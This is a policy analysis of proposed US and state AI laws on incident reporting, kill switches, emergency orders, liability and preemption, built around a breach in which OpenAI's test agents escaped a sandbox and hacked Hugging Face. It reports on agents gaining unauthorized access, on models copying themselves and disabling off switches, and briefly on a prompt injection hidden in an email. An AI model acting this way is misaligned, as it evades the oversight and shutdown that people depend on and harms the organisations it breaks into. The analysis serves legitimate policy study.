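Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on June 25 that deals only with incident reporting. He thinks a separate bill could win support from both parties faster than a broad package (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026). The bill has been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since its introduction (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026).

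Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to report attempts by a model to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems. They would also have to report certain abilities before anyone has misused the model, including materially helping attacks on critical infrastructure, helping people build weapons they could not otherwise build, and greatly speeding up AI research without prompting. The requirement would cover near misses, such as a thief reaching a server that holds a model's weights and leaving only because his connection failed.

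The rule on abilities could produce many reports. GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardened network would probably qualify, as would similar successes by any stronger model after it. Commerce could limit the number of reports through its power to decide which models the bill covers, but it would have to choose the thresholds within 180 days.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill that Moran sponsors with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a lower threshold for harm. It covers conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The hospital attack would meet both thresholds. The bill also covers a model that interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It excludes anything that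 happens during structured testing.

California's SB 53, in force since January, covers nearly the same four kinds of incident as the FRONTIER Act. But it counts stolen weights or a loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury, a condition the federal bill drops. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's definitions. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes incident reporting in both states, but for Illinois it mentions only the yearly audits that begin in 2028.

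### The July breach under each deadline

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. Each deadline in the table runs from July 20, as if every rule had been in force.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Date due | Would the breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary for AI Security | 72 hours | July 23 | Probably, as a loss of control |
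| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Secretary | 7 days | July 27 | Yes, if Commerce had designated the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | 15 days | August 4 | Probably not, because it began in a test |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | August 4 | Probably not, because it injured nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | State officials | 72 hours | July 23 | Probably not, for the same reason |

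Some deadlines are shorter in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act and the California law, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell law enforcement or a similar authority. Moran's bill would also require faster reports of imminent or ongoing danger but would let Commerce set the deadline. Senator Mark Warner's testing bill would create only a voluntary reporting system, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

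Banks and hospitals would not have learned anything sooner from these reports. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted its role on July 21. The earliest report in the table was due on July 23. The FRONTIER Act also keeps incident reports confidential, and none of the three federal bills requires officials to warn the institutions at risk. Moran's bill lets Commerce share reports with other agencies, so CISA could have issued an alert, but the bill sets no deadline for one.

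The result changes if the reporting period started earlier. Under the FRONTIER Act, it starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in their work. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, so a report would have been due by June 3 at the latest. If that was not enough to start the period, the alert of June 26–27, when agents took control of the internal software store, might have been. A report would then have been due by June 30, 11 days before the attack began.

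OpenAI could have argued that agents exploring its own software store were not a loss of control, especially since the bill does not define the term. But a team with 72 hours to decide whether to notify the government will probably consult the company's lawyers and senior managers. In May, that conversation might have been more useful than the report itself, because the people who knew about the message board were not talking to the people who could stop the tests.

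### What officials could do with a report

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's report would have to include only the date, an explanation of why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation and would have to read every developer's report, but could not subpoena documents or witnesses. Commerce under Moran's bill and Homeland Security under the Kill Switch Act would both have that power. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports under the FRONTIER Act. Congress would get anonymized totals once a year, starting in January 2028. A developer that failed to report could owe up to $1 million a day.

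Moran's bill would notify Congress faster, giving Commerce 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and several committee chairs of a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. If a developer filed on July 27, these lawmakers would hear by July 29. OpenAI had begun stopping its tests by then, so Commerce might have decided that the danger was over. The deadline would then be 30 days after the developer's follow-up report.

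A developer is more likely to report a mistake if the report cannot be used to punish it. Moran's bill would therefore bar using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and agencies could base enforcement on it only to enforce the reporting duty itself. Similarly, a pilot who promptly files a confidential report with NASA about an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and these reports have exposed hazards that no crash had yet revealed.

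Under this protection, a bank that lost money in an incident could still sue, but it would have to prove its case without the report, and the developer holds most of the other evidence. Officials could use the report to prevent harm, including by acting against a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection, so developers' lawyers may be more cautious about what they write.

The FRONTIER Act lets members of the public, including employees, report incidents confidentially, so under it an OpenAI engineer could have described the message board in May. But the bill does not protect that engineer from being fired, whereas California's law protects whistleblowers.

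The July text also gives officials few powers between receiving a report and stopping a model. If they read that a very large developer's sandbox has failed, they can order a new assessment of the developer, but can't order it to fix the sandbox unless catastrophe is imminent. Lori Trahan's November revisions would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast.

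### The Kill Switch Act's shutdown orders

The Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security, acting through CISA, write rules within 90 days of enactment. Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, meaning the process by which a trained model produces answers;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
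- shut the whole system down.

The bill would require the department to consider a graduated system when writing these rules, though it would not have to adopt one. Such a system might start with slowing the model or disabling one ability, then move to suspending the model, and end in a shutdown only if those steps were not enough.

Once the Homeland Security Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the department can order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident." The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and tell operators and users how the order affects them. The department checks that the company has complied, if necessary by inspecting its premises.

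Homeland Security can issue the order only after a model has done something on the bill's list, even if AISI has already found that a new model could disable a water plant. The list includes warning signs such as hiding an ability from a monitor, so an order does not necessarily require a death. But the exclusion for testing leaves out many of the occasions when people would see those signs. If a developer saw a model sabotage its own off switch in a laboratory test, that might not trigger either a report or an order.

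A department that thought the exclusion too wide could argue that a test is no longer structured once the agents leave it and reach the internet. The bill's definition of red-teaming, an adversarial form of testing, requires "a controlled environment," which the internet is not. That argument would not settle whether an unreleased model was covered at all.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) lists ARI, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI among the bill's supporters. Lieu told CNBC that hacks by closed-weight models had made the bill urgent (*'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By November, Crowell & Moring listed mandatory kill switches among the ideas with bipartisan support. The sponsors still have to reintroduce the bill in January.

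### The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders

Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." An order can cover one group of customers, one purpose or one way of reaching the model, and it must state what would end it.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can issue the order at once and explain why in writing. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If Commerce has published methods for judging the danger, it must apply them before making that finding.

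Suppose each official issued an order on March 1, 2027, and the developer used all the time it had to object:

| Step | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer asks the department to reconsider | March 3 | March 11 |
| Department must decide | March 8 | April 10 |
| Ordinary court challenge | Possible at once, until April 30 | Possible only after a final order |
| Order expires | No set date | April 15 if provisional; July 9 if Commerce makes it final on April 10 |
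| Highest civil penalty for defying it | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

Objecting does not suspend the order under either act. Under the Kill Switch Act, if Homeland Security does not answer the objection within five days, the objection fails and the developer must go to the federal appeals court in Washington to continue the challenge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer gets a hearing at which Commerce must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Commerce Secretary may choose the hearing officer. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Willful defiance is a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

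Commerce has the fuller procedure, but the developer waits longer to get before a judge. In the example, no court could hear an ordinary challenge for 40 days, though the developer could argue at any time that the law itself was unconstitutional. After the 40 days, the federal district court in Washington could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, so a judge who thought the evidence weak but reasonable would have to leave the order in place.

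The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of great harm. On a literal reading, the chance must be present or impending, but the harm itself could be years away. The Secretary could argue that any model able to attack a company like Change Healthcare qualifies. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent," but the sponsors could remove the doubt by requiring the harm itself to be imminent.

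The Hugging Face breach probably would not have justified an order under the ordinary meaning of the standard for issuing one. OpenAI's agents stole credentials and code, but nothing they were doing was close to killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion in property. The breach could therefore be serious enough to report within 72 hours but not serious enough for Commerce to stop the model.

Only licensed verification organizations are required to refer an imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary, and they review only the largest developers. An incident report from a smaller developer goes to the Under Secretary, and the bill does not require any further action. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns themselves.

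### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to go to a federal judge before halting a model, rather than after. The Senate talks led by Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar broke off in September without an agreed text, so a Senate bill could still use either approach.

American law has precedents for letting an agency restrict a dangerous product on its own and for requiring it to go to court first. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by its own order in March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to ask a federal court to seize an imminently hazardous product. The usual argument for letting officials act before going to court is that an aircraft can kill hundreds of people on its next flight.

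Courts can act quickly. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. In 1971 the Nixon administration sued to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against it 15 days later. The justices put a heavy burden on officials who wanted to prevent publication, and the government could face the same burden if a developer claimed that publishing a model was speech.

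Evidence is the harder problem, because a judge would have to decide within hours whether test results, some of them classified, pointed to a disaster. If judges tended to defer to officials in such cases, the court would add delay without much protection. If they demanded proof, a dangerous model might stay available while lawyers argued. A bill could let Commerce act alone for a few days and require a judge's approval after that.

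### What a shutdown would do to banks and hospitals

A shutdown order would affect customers who had done nothing wrong. A hospital's record system might send doctors' recorded notes to a model that a software supplier rents from the developer. If the developer stopped the model, hospital staff would see errors on their screens. The developer has to notify users "to the extent practicable," but it may know only the supplier and not the hospital.

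Doctors who lose an AI model for a week can type their own notes, but a bank that uses one to screen payments would find it harder to replace. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and its software flags 2% of them, or 20,000, as suspicious. An AI agent clears most of these, and the bank's 40 investigators can check 50 each, or 2,000 a day. Without the agent, 18,000 flagged payments go unchecked every day. After seven days, the longest a developer would wait for an answer from Homeland Security, the backlog is 126,000. The bank can hold these payments, which delays honest customers' money, or release them and let some fraud through.

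Shutting down a model can also leave an agent's task half finished. If the agent was paying a company's wages, someone has to find out which employees were paid. A shutdown may not end an attack either. The agents at Hugging Face ran their own code on its servers, and a program left on a server can keep running after the model that wrote it has stopped. The records that the Kill Switch Act requires companies to preserve would help investigators find such programs.

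None of the bills requires anyone to keep a service running. The Kill Switch Act comes closest, because Homeland Security must consider backup systems, earlier versions of a model and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. The department's orders, however, are judged by whether the action is proportionate to the incident, and that test does not require it to count the hospitals that would lose a service. The FRONTIER Act does not mention continuity of service, but an order must include a timetable, which Commerce could use to give hospitals several days to switch.

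Commerce could also exempt them, but whether that is sensible depends on the danger:

- If criminals are misusing a model, cutting off their accounts or blocking one ability may be enough, and hospitals can keep using it.
- If an update has made the model unreliable, customers can return to the previous version.
- If the model itself is breaking into systems against its instructions, a hospital or bank that has given it access to its network may be the worst place to leave it running.

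An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover the model it names and models derived from it. The previous version would usually remain legal unless Commerce named it too. A supplier that had fine-tuned the banned model for hospitals would lose its own version as well. It would recover faster if it had kept the previous version of the model tested and ready, but the bill does not require the supplier or the developer to do so.

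The grounding of the 737 MAX shows why it matters how many customers rely on a single product. Southwest Airlines had 34 of the planes in a fleet of about 750, so it canceled flights but kept operating. An airline that flew only the MAX would have had to stop. Similarly, a large bank that uses several AI models would keep operating if one were shut down, while a community bank whose supplier uses only one might not.

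### Models that nobody can switch off

A developer can shut down a model that runs on computers the developer owns or rents. Once the weights are published, other people have copies on their own machines, so an order can stop further downloads but cannot disable a copy that a criminal already has.

The Kill Switch Act mostly avoids the problem of shutting down a model whose weights are public. It covers companies that provide a model through a hosted service or a similar mechanism, which would leave out a developer that only publishes weights. If it did cover such developers, they would have no way to comply, because nobody can shut down copies that others have already downloaded. No order could undo a theft of weights either, but a report of the theft within 72 hours is still useful because officials could warn hospitals that the model's safeguards no longer protected them.

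A model might also try to avoid being switched off. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling the switch, or trying to do these things. Most of the well-known examples come from experiments designed to test whether a model would behave this way, so they don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

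Hardware limits where a copy of a model could run. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte. Holding it in memory would take 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, far more than a small hospital has. A copy would need a data center, whose owner could cut the power if he knew the copy was there. He might not find out in time, since OpenAI's agents used other companies' cloud services for days.

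### Mistakes and political pressure

A needless shutdown could be expensive. If a model's service is worth $100 million a day to its customers, a 45-day shutdown would cost them $4.5 billion. If the catastrophe that officials fear would cost $100 billion, the shutdown is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than 4.5 percentage points. If blocking one dangerous ability instead cost $5 million a day, the total over the same period would be $225 million, and the order would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability by more than 0.225 percentage points. Officials who are unsure therefore have a strong reason to try the narrowest order first, provided that it works.

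Officials could also use shutdown orders to punish a company they dislike. The administration, which is in a legal dispute with Anthropic, has already used export controls against the company's models. Under the Kill Switch Act, a Secretary who answers to the President would decide whether an incident had occurred, order the shutdown and rule on the first appeal, and the order would have no end date.

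The FRONTIER Act would give more protection by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Using another law for that purpose would be unlawful, and the developer could sue. But the rule applies only if that risk is the government's stated or provable reason. Officials could justify export controls as a way to keep a model from Chinese spies and deny that catastrophic risk was a reason.

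Secrecy weakens the protection somewhat. Commerce must publish its final orders, with redactions, but not its provisional ones. Congressional committees would learn of a provisional order within three days, but the public and the developer's competitors might have no official account of it for weeks. A hospital that lost a service might not know whether an outage or a government order had caused it.

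Foreign customers have already noticed that Washington can restrict American models. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, which had followed the White House's abrupt restrictions on new models. A law that provided for a hearing, an expiry date and court review might reassure a foreign bank more than export controls imposed overnight. But it would also confirm that Washington could turn off the bank's software, which might lead some banks to choose an open-weight Chinese model.

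The official could also leave this power unused, because both bills allow action without requiring it. Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI. A Secretary who feared a fall in the stock market could receive a report of stolen weights and do nothing, and neither bill gives a hospital a way to demand an order.

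## Liability, penalties and the role of the states

A hospital that cannot make officials act against a model can still sue after the harm is done. No federal statute specifies when an AI developer must pay for damage its model causes, so liability depends on contracts and on state law that courts developed for other products.

### One claim, from patient to developer

Suppose a hospital rents record software, and the supplier uses a developer's frontier model to summarize patients' charts. A woman arrives at the emergency room, and the summary omits the blood thinner she takes. The doctor gives her a drug that interacts dangerously with it, and she suffers a brain hemorrhage. Her losses come to $2 million.

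The patient would normally sue the doctor and the hospital. To win a negligence claim, she must show that they owed her a duty of care, that they did less than a competent doctor or hospital would have done, and that this caused her injury. The hospital can't simply blame the software if a careful doctor would have checked the full chart. If the jury sides with her, the hospital or its insurer pays the $2 million.

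The hospital can then try to recover the money from its supplier, but software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If the hospital pays $120,000 a year, it gets back at most 6% of what it paid the patient. The supplier usually has a similar contract with the developer, which offers the model "as is" and tells customers to have a person check important answers. Most of the loss therefore stays with the hospital, which knows the least about the model.

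Even large companies run into these limits. After a faulty CrowdStrike update forced Delta Air Lines to cancel thousands of flights in July 2024, Delta put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability to the single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, a more serious form of carelessness that such limits often don't cover.

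The patient signed none of these contracts, so she can sue the developer directly for the full amount. Product liability may be her best route, because in many states she would have to prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. However, product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. That ruling came early in the case, and a developer could argue that it has little bearing on a general model inside another company's record software.

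### Proving that the model caused the harm

If the hospital kept the faulty summary, the patient has good evidence, but she must still show that the doctor would have noticed the blood thinner without the summary. An expert may be unable to reproduce the error, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time of the trial, and even the same model can give different answers to the same request.

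If nobody kept the summary, she may have to rely on statistics. Suppose doctors miss a dangerous combination in 2 of every 1,000 cases without the software and in 3 of every 1,000 with it. The software then accounts for one mistake in three. Civil courts generally require a probability above 50% that the software caused the harm, so with only these figures she would lose, even though the software had harmed many patients.

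Liability is even harder to establish for criminal attacks. A family whose relative died after an attack on a hospital would first have to identify the model used, and the only record of it may be on the attacker's computer. Courts also tend to hold the criminal responsible rather than the company that made the tool, unless the company should have foreseen the crime. A developer whose own tests showed that its model could break into a hospital's network would have trouble arguing that the attack was unforeseeable.

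Federal rules generally limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorized bank transfer to $50 if she reports a stolen card or password within two business days. But the rules usually treat a transfer as authorized if she gave her password to the person who made it. A bank could argue that the same applies to a transfer made by an AI agent that she let into her account, even if a hidden instruction in an email caused the agent to make it.

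If the bank's own AI agent sends customers' wages to the wrong accounts, the bank has to correct the error. Customers who missed a rent payment as a result would have little chance of successfully suing the model's developer, because many states bar negligence suits between strangers over purely financial losses.

### A duty of care for developers

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a federal duty of care that would apply before anyone was harmed. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (September 15, 2026) relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist familiar with the talks. Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary could require a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products.

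In a negligence suit, the injured person has to show that the defendant was careless. The reported plan would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to show that it was being careful, and officials could check.

Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable." Judges have long interpreted the word, and they don't simply accept an industry's usual practice. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not having working radios that would have warned its crews of a storm, although few tugs carried them. By that reasoning, a developer could not defend weak safeguards by showing that its four main rivals had the same ones.

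Another approach, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. By that reasoning, it would be unreasonable to leave out a $50 million filter that would reduce the expected loss by $4.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act's benefits test might excuse leaving it out, so a duty of care based on the 1947 comparison would be stricter.

The likelihood of a disaster is hard to estimate, so if the law left "reasonable" undefined, one Commerce Secretary might accept a developer's own estimate and the next might reject it. Written standards would make developers' duty more predictable, but officials would have to keep updating them.

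The talks stalled at the end of September. Trump said at the time that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new rules. The negotiators do not appear to have published a text by early December, and it is unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of the duty or only the government could enforce it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed broader rights to sue. Her discussion draft of March 18, the Trump America AI Act, would allow negligence, warranty and strict liability claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Strict liability means the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The draft covers financial as well as physical harm, so a bank's customers could sue.

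Under Blackburn's draft, the injured patient could sue the developer without first settling whether software is a product. If the hospital had contributed to the harm, she could collect the full $2 million from either the hospital or the developer. A contract that unreasonably limited the developer's liability would be unenforceable, which would help the hospital recover the developer's share. But a hospital that had substantially modified the model would count as a developer, so hospitals that fine-tune open-weight models would take on new risk. A House Democrat has also circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

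### The dispute over exempting AI companies

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that Congress should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. He told a House committee in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. In a CNBC interview reported in JawaPos' *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI* (2026), he held OpenAI's managers, not its agents, responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) quotes him telling the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility."

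The economic case for his view is that a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and knows better than the government which precautions are cheapest. Liability also suits an administration that doesn't want new rules, because it needs no new agency. But it depends on victims being able to win in court, and under present law most of them would have trouble recovering anything from a developer. Refusing developers an exemption would therefore preserve a right to sue that few hospitals could use.

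Bessent said that AI companies were asking for an exemption. FedScoop gives two examples: OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have limited liability for harm from AI, and Amodei's September essay asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations among companies. His request sounds more like protection from antitrust law, which can punish competitors for agreeing to slow down, than protection from lawsuits by injured patients.

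There are serious arguments for limiting liability in some way. A company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion caused a $500 billion disaster, its victims would recover at most a fifth of their losses, and the threat of lawsuits would deter the developer no more than if the damage had been $100 billion. Since 1957 federal law has capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident but required reactor owners to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, now worth roughly $16 billion. In the 1980s, after lawsuits had driven several vaccine makers out of the market, Congress created a fund that pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault.

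Lawsuits can also discourage careful record-keeping, because an engineer's memo about a dangerous test result may become evidence against the company. This is why Representative Nathaniel Moran's incident reporting bill would keep most reports from being used against the developers that file them.

These arguments support limiting developers' liability only if developers give something in return, such as insurance or a compensation fund. The FRONTIER Act protects the licensed reviewers of AI models from most lawsuits, but it doesn't give developers that protection or give victims a new right to sue them.

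### What the penalties would cost

The federal bills would penalize developers for breaking procedural rules. A developer that filed every report on time and obeyed every order would owe no fine under them, even if a criminal used its model to shut down 12 hospitals. If a developer did have to pay a penalty, the affected hospitals would receive none of it.

The table shows each daily penalty as a percentage of two companies' daily revenue. Anthropic's is about $38 million, based on the annual rate it reported in February 2026, and Alphabet's is about $960 million, based on its 2024 sales. Both companies have grown since, so the percentages are now lower.

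| Violation | Penalty per day | Share of Anthropic's daily revenue | Share of Alphabet's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: operating without registration | $10,000 | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Secure AI Act: late access for NSA testers | At least $100,000 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| FRONTIER Act: breaking publication, reporting or assessment rules | Up to $1 million | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act: refusing to take part in testing | At least $1 million | 2.6% | 0.1% |
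| FRONTIER Act: defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million | 26% | 1% |
| AI Kill Switch Act: defying a shutdown order | Up to $20 million | 52% | 2% |

A fixed sum affects the companies very differently. Alphabet could defy an emergency order for a month and owe about $300 million, less than its average daily revenue. European privacy law avoids this by setting its highest fines at up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $14 billion for Alphabet based on its 2024 revenue.

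For a company that size, the threat of prison matters more. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act released by Lori Trahan's office, willfully violating an emergency order carries up to 10 years in prison. The same maximum applies to anyone who directs someone else to violate one, so executives could personally face prison. Failing to publish a safety plan or report an incident carries no criminal penalty.

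### Prosecuting AI-assisted hacking

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing three existing criminal laws, on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud, against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization." The order specifically includes people who use AI agents to steal data.

The order doesn't create a new crime, because only Congress can. Someone who told ARTEX to break into a bank was already breaking the law. The order may lead prosecutors to spend more time on such cases, though many of the attackers are probably abroad and hard to arrest.

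Federal hacking and wire fraud laws probably wouldn't apply to a developer whose agent broke into a system by itself. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access to a computer. Wire fraud requires a plan to cheat someone. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to solve test tasks, and nothing public indicates that any of them meant for the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

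A prosecutor could try to show intent if managers learned that their agents were breaking into another company's systems and let them continue. The known timeline looks more like carelessness than intent. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, but the company did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents until July 20, after it had begun stopping the tests.

The hacking statute also lets victims sue, but not over negligent software design, and a developer would probably describe a failed sandbox as negligent design. Hugging Face could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim under state law. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, addresses the gap in the hacking statute by allowing lawsuits over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

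### What three states already require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety plan explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their model weights. These developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The comparison below draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis from June.

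| Law | Start | Additional requirements | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Protection for whistleblowers, with an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Ownership and business details filed with the state | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Whistleblower protection, ownership filings and outside audits | $3 million for a repeat violation |

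Only the state can enforce the safety rules in California and New York, so a hospital can't sue under them. But developers' published safety plans could still help a hospital in an ordinary negligence case. If a developer promised in its plan to test each model for hacking ability and then skipped the test, the hospital's lawyers could use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

### The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause

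Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what the three state laws require. Anthropic's draft bill would displace state rules in the same areas, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

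States would keep their generally applicable laws, so the injured patient's negligence suit would survive. They could also regulate hospitals and banks that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. The clause doesn't mention whistleblowers, so California's and Illinois's protections for them would probably survive too. A state might be able to require every developer to maintain an off switch, because an off switch isn't disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

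California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new" because the law has been in force since January 2026. The sponsors probably wanted to displace it, but a court would have to decide whether the wording does so.

Section 9, the preemption clause, could leave a one-year gap in safety plan rules because it has no delayed start, while the federal duty to publish a safety plan begins a year after enactment. If the bill had become law on March 1, 2027, California could have lost the power to enforce its safety plan rule that day, and the federal rule would have applied only from March 1, 2028. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but the July clause has no end date.

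The bill would let a state attorney general who opted in sue a developer for the federal penalties. The state's case would have to stop if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violations, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement could therefore end the state's case if a court entered it as a final judgment.

### The reported revision

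Lori Trahan's November summary proposes replacing the clause with "floor preemption," which displaces weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

It may be hard to tell which law is more protective. The FRONTIER Act has the broader duty to report stolen weights, for example, but only California's SB 53 protects an employee who reveals the theft. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might uphold or strike down all of SB 53, while one who compared them rule by rule might keep its whistleblower protection and displace its reporting rule. Comparing rule by rule would protect people better, but developers would have to follow a mixture of federal and state rules.

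Fines are hard to compare too. The federal maximum is $1 million for each day a violation continues. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws don't clearly set a daily cap, so a state might be able to penalize several violations on the same day.

### One national rule or state experiments

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest state's rule can become the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. The developer's staff might also have to file several different reports while they are trying to stop an attack.

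Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. At a panel on December 1, he warned that states could define AI products differently and that the cost of following inconsistent rules would fall most heavily on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group also estimates, according to Broadband Breakfast, that the federal budget would gain about $600 billion by 2035 if Congress displaced the states' AI laws, but most of that is extra tax revenue based on the group's own assumptions about faster AI adoption.

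These figures are of little use for judging frontier safety laws. The 131 laws cover every kind of AI, and only three states have comparable rules for frontier developers. Those rules are similar and exempt small businesses from their heaviest duties. The argument about cost is much stronger for rules on chatbots or hiring software, which affect thousands of companies.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, told the same panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress can use. He also objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." In June he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter warning that the technology industry would use such a clause in court to strike down state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. But Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic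 risks that cross state lines, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

The three states have not yet given Congress much evidence about which approach works best, because their laws are similar and the main difference, Illinois's audits, won't produce results until 2028. The better argument for state laws may be that they already exist. A federal rule that displaced them and then went unenforced would leave hospitals worse off.

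Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wants Congress to adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders for a strong federal floor that leaves states free to go further. A floor wouldn't give the industry the single rule it wants, but states would have less reason to add to it if it were strong enough.

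### Pressure on states without a new statute

Congress has already rejected broad preemption once, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order that December created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

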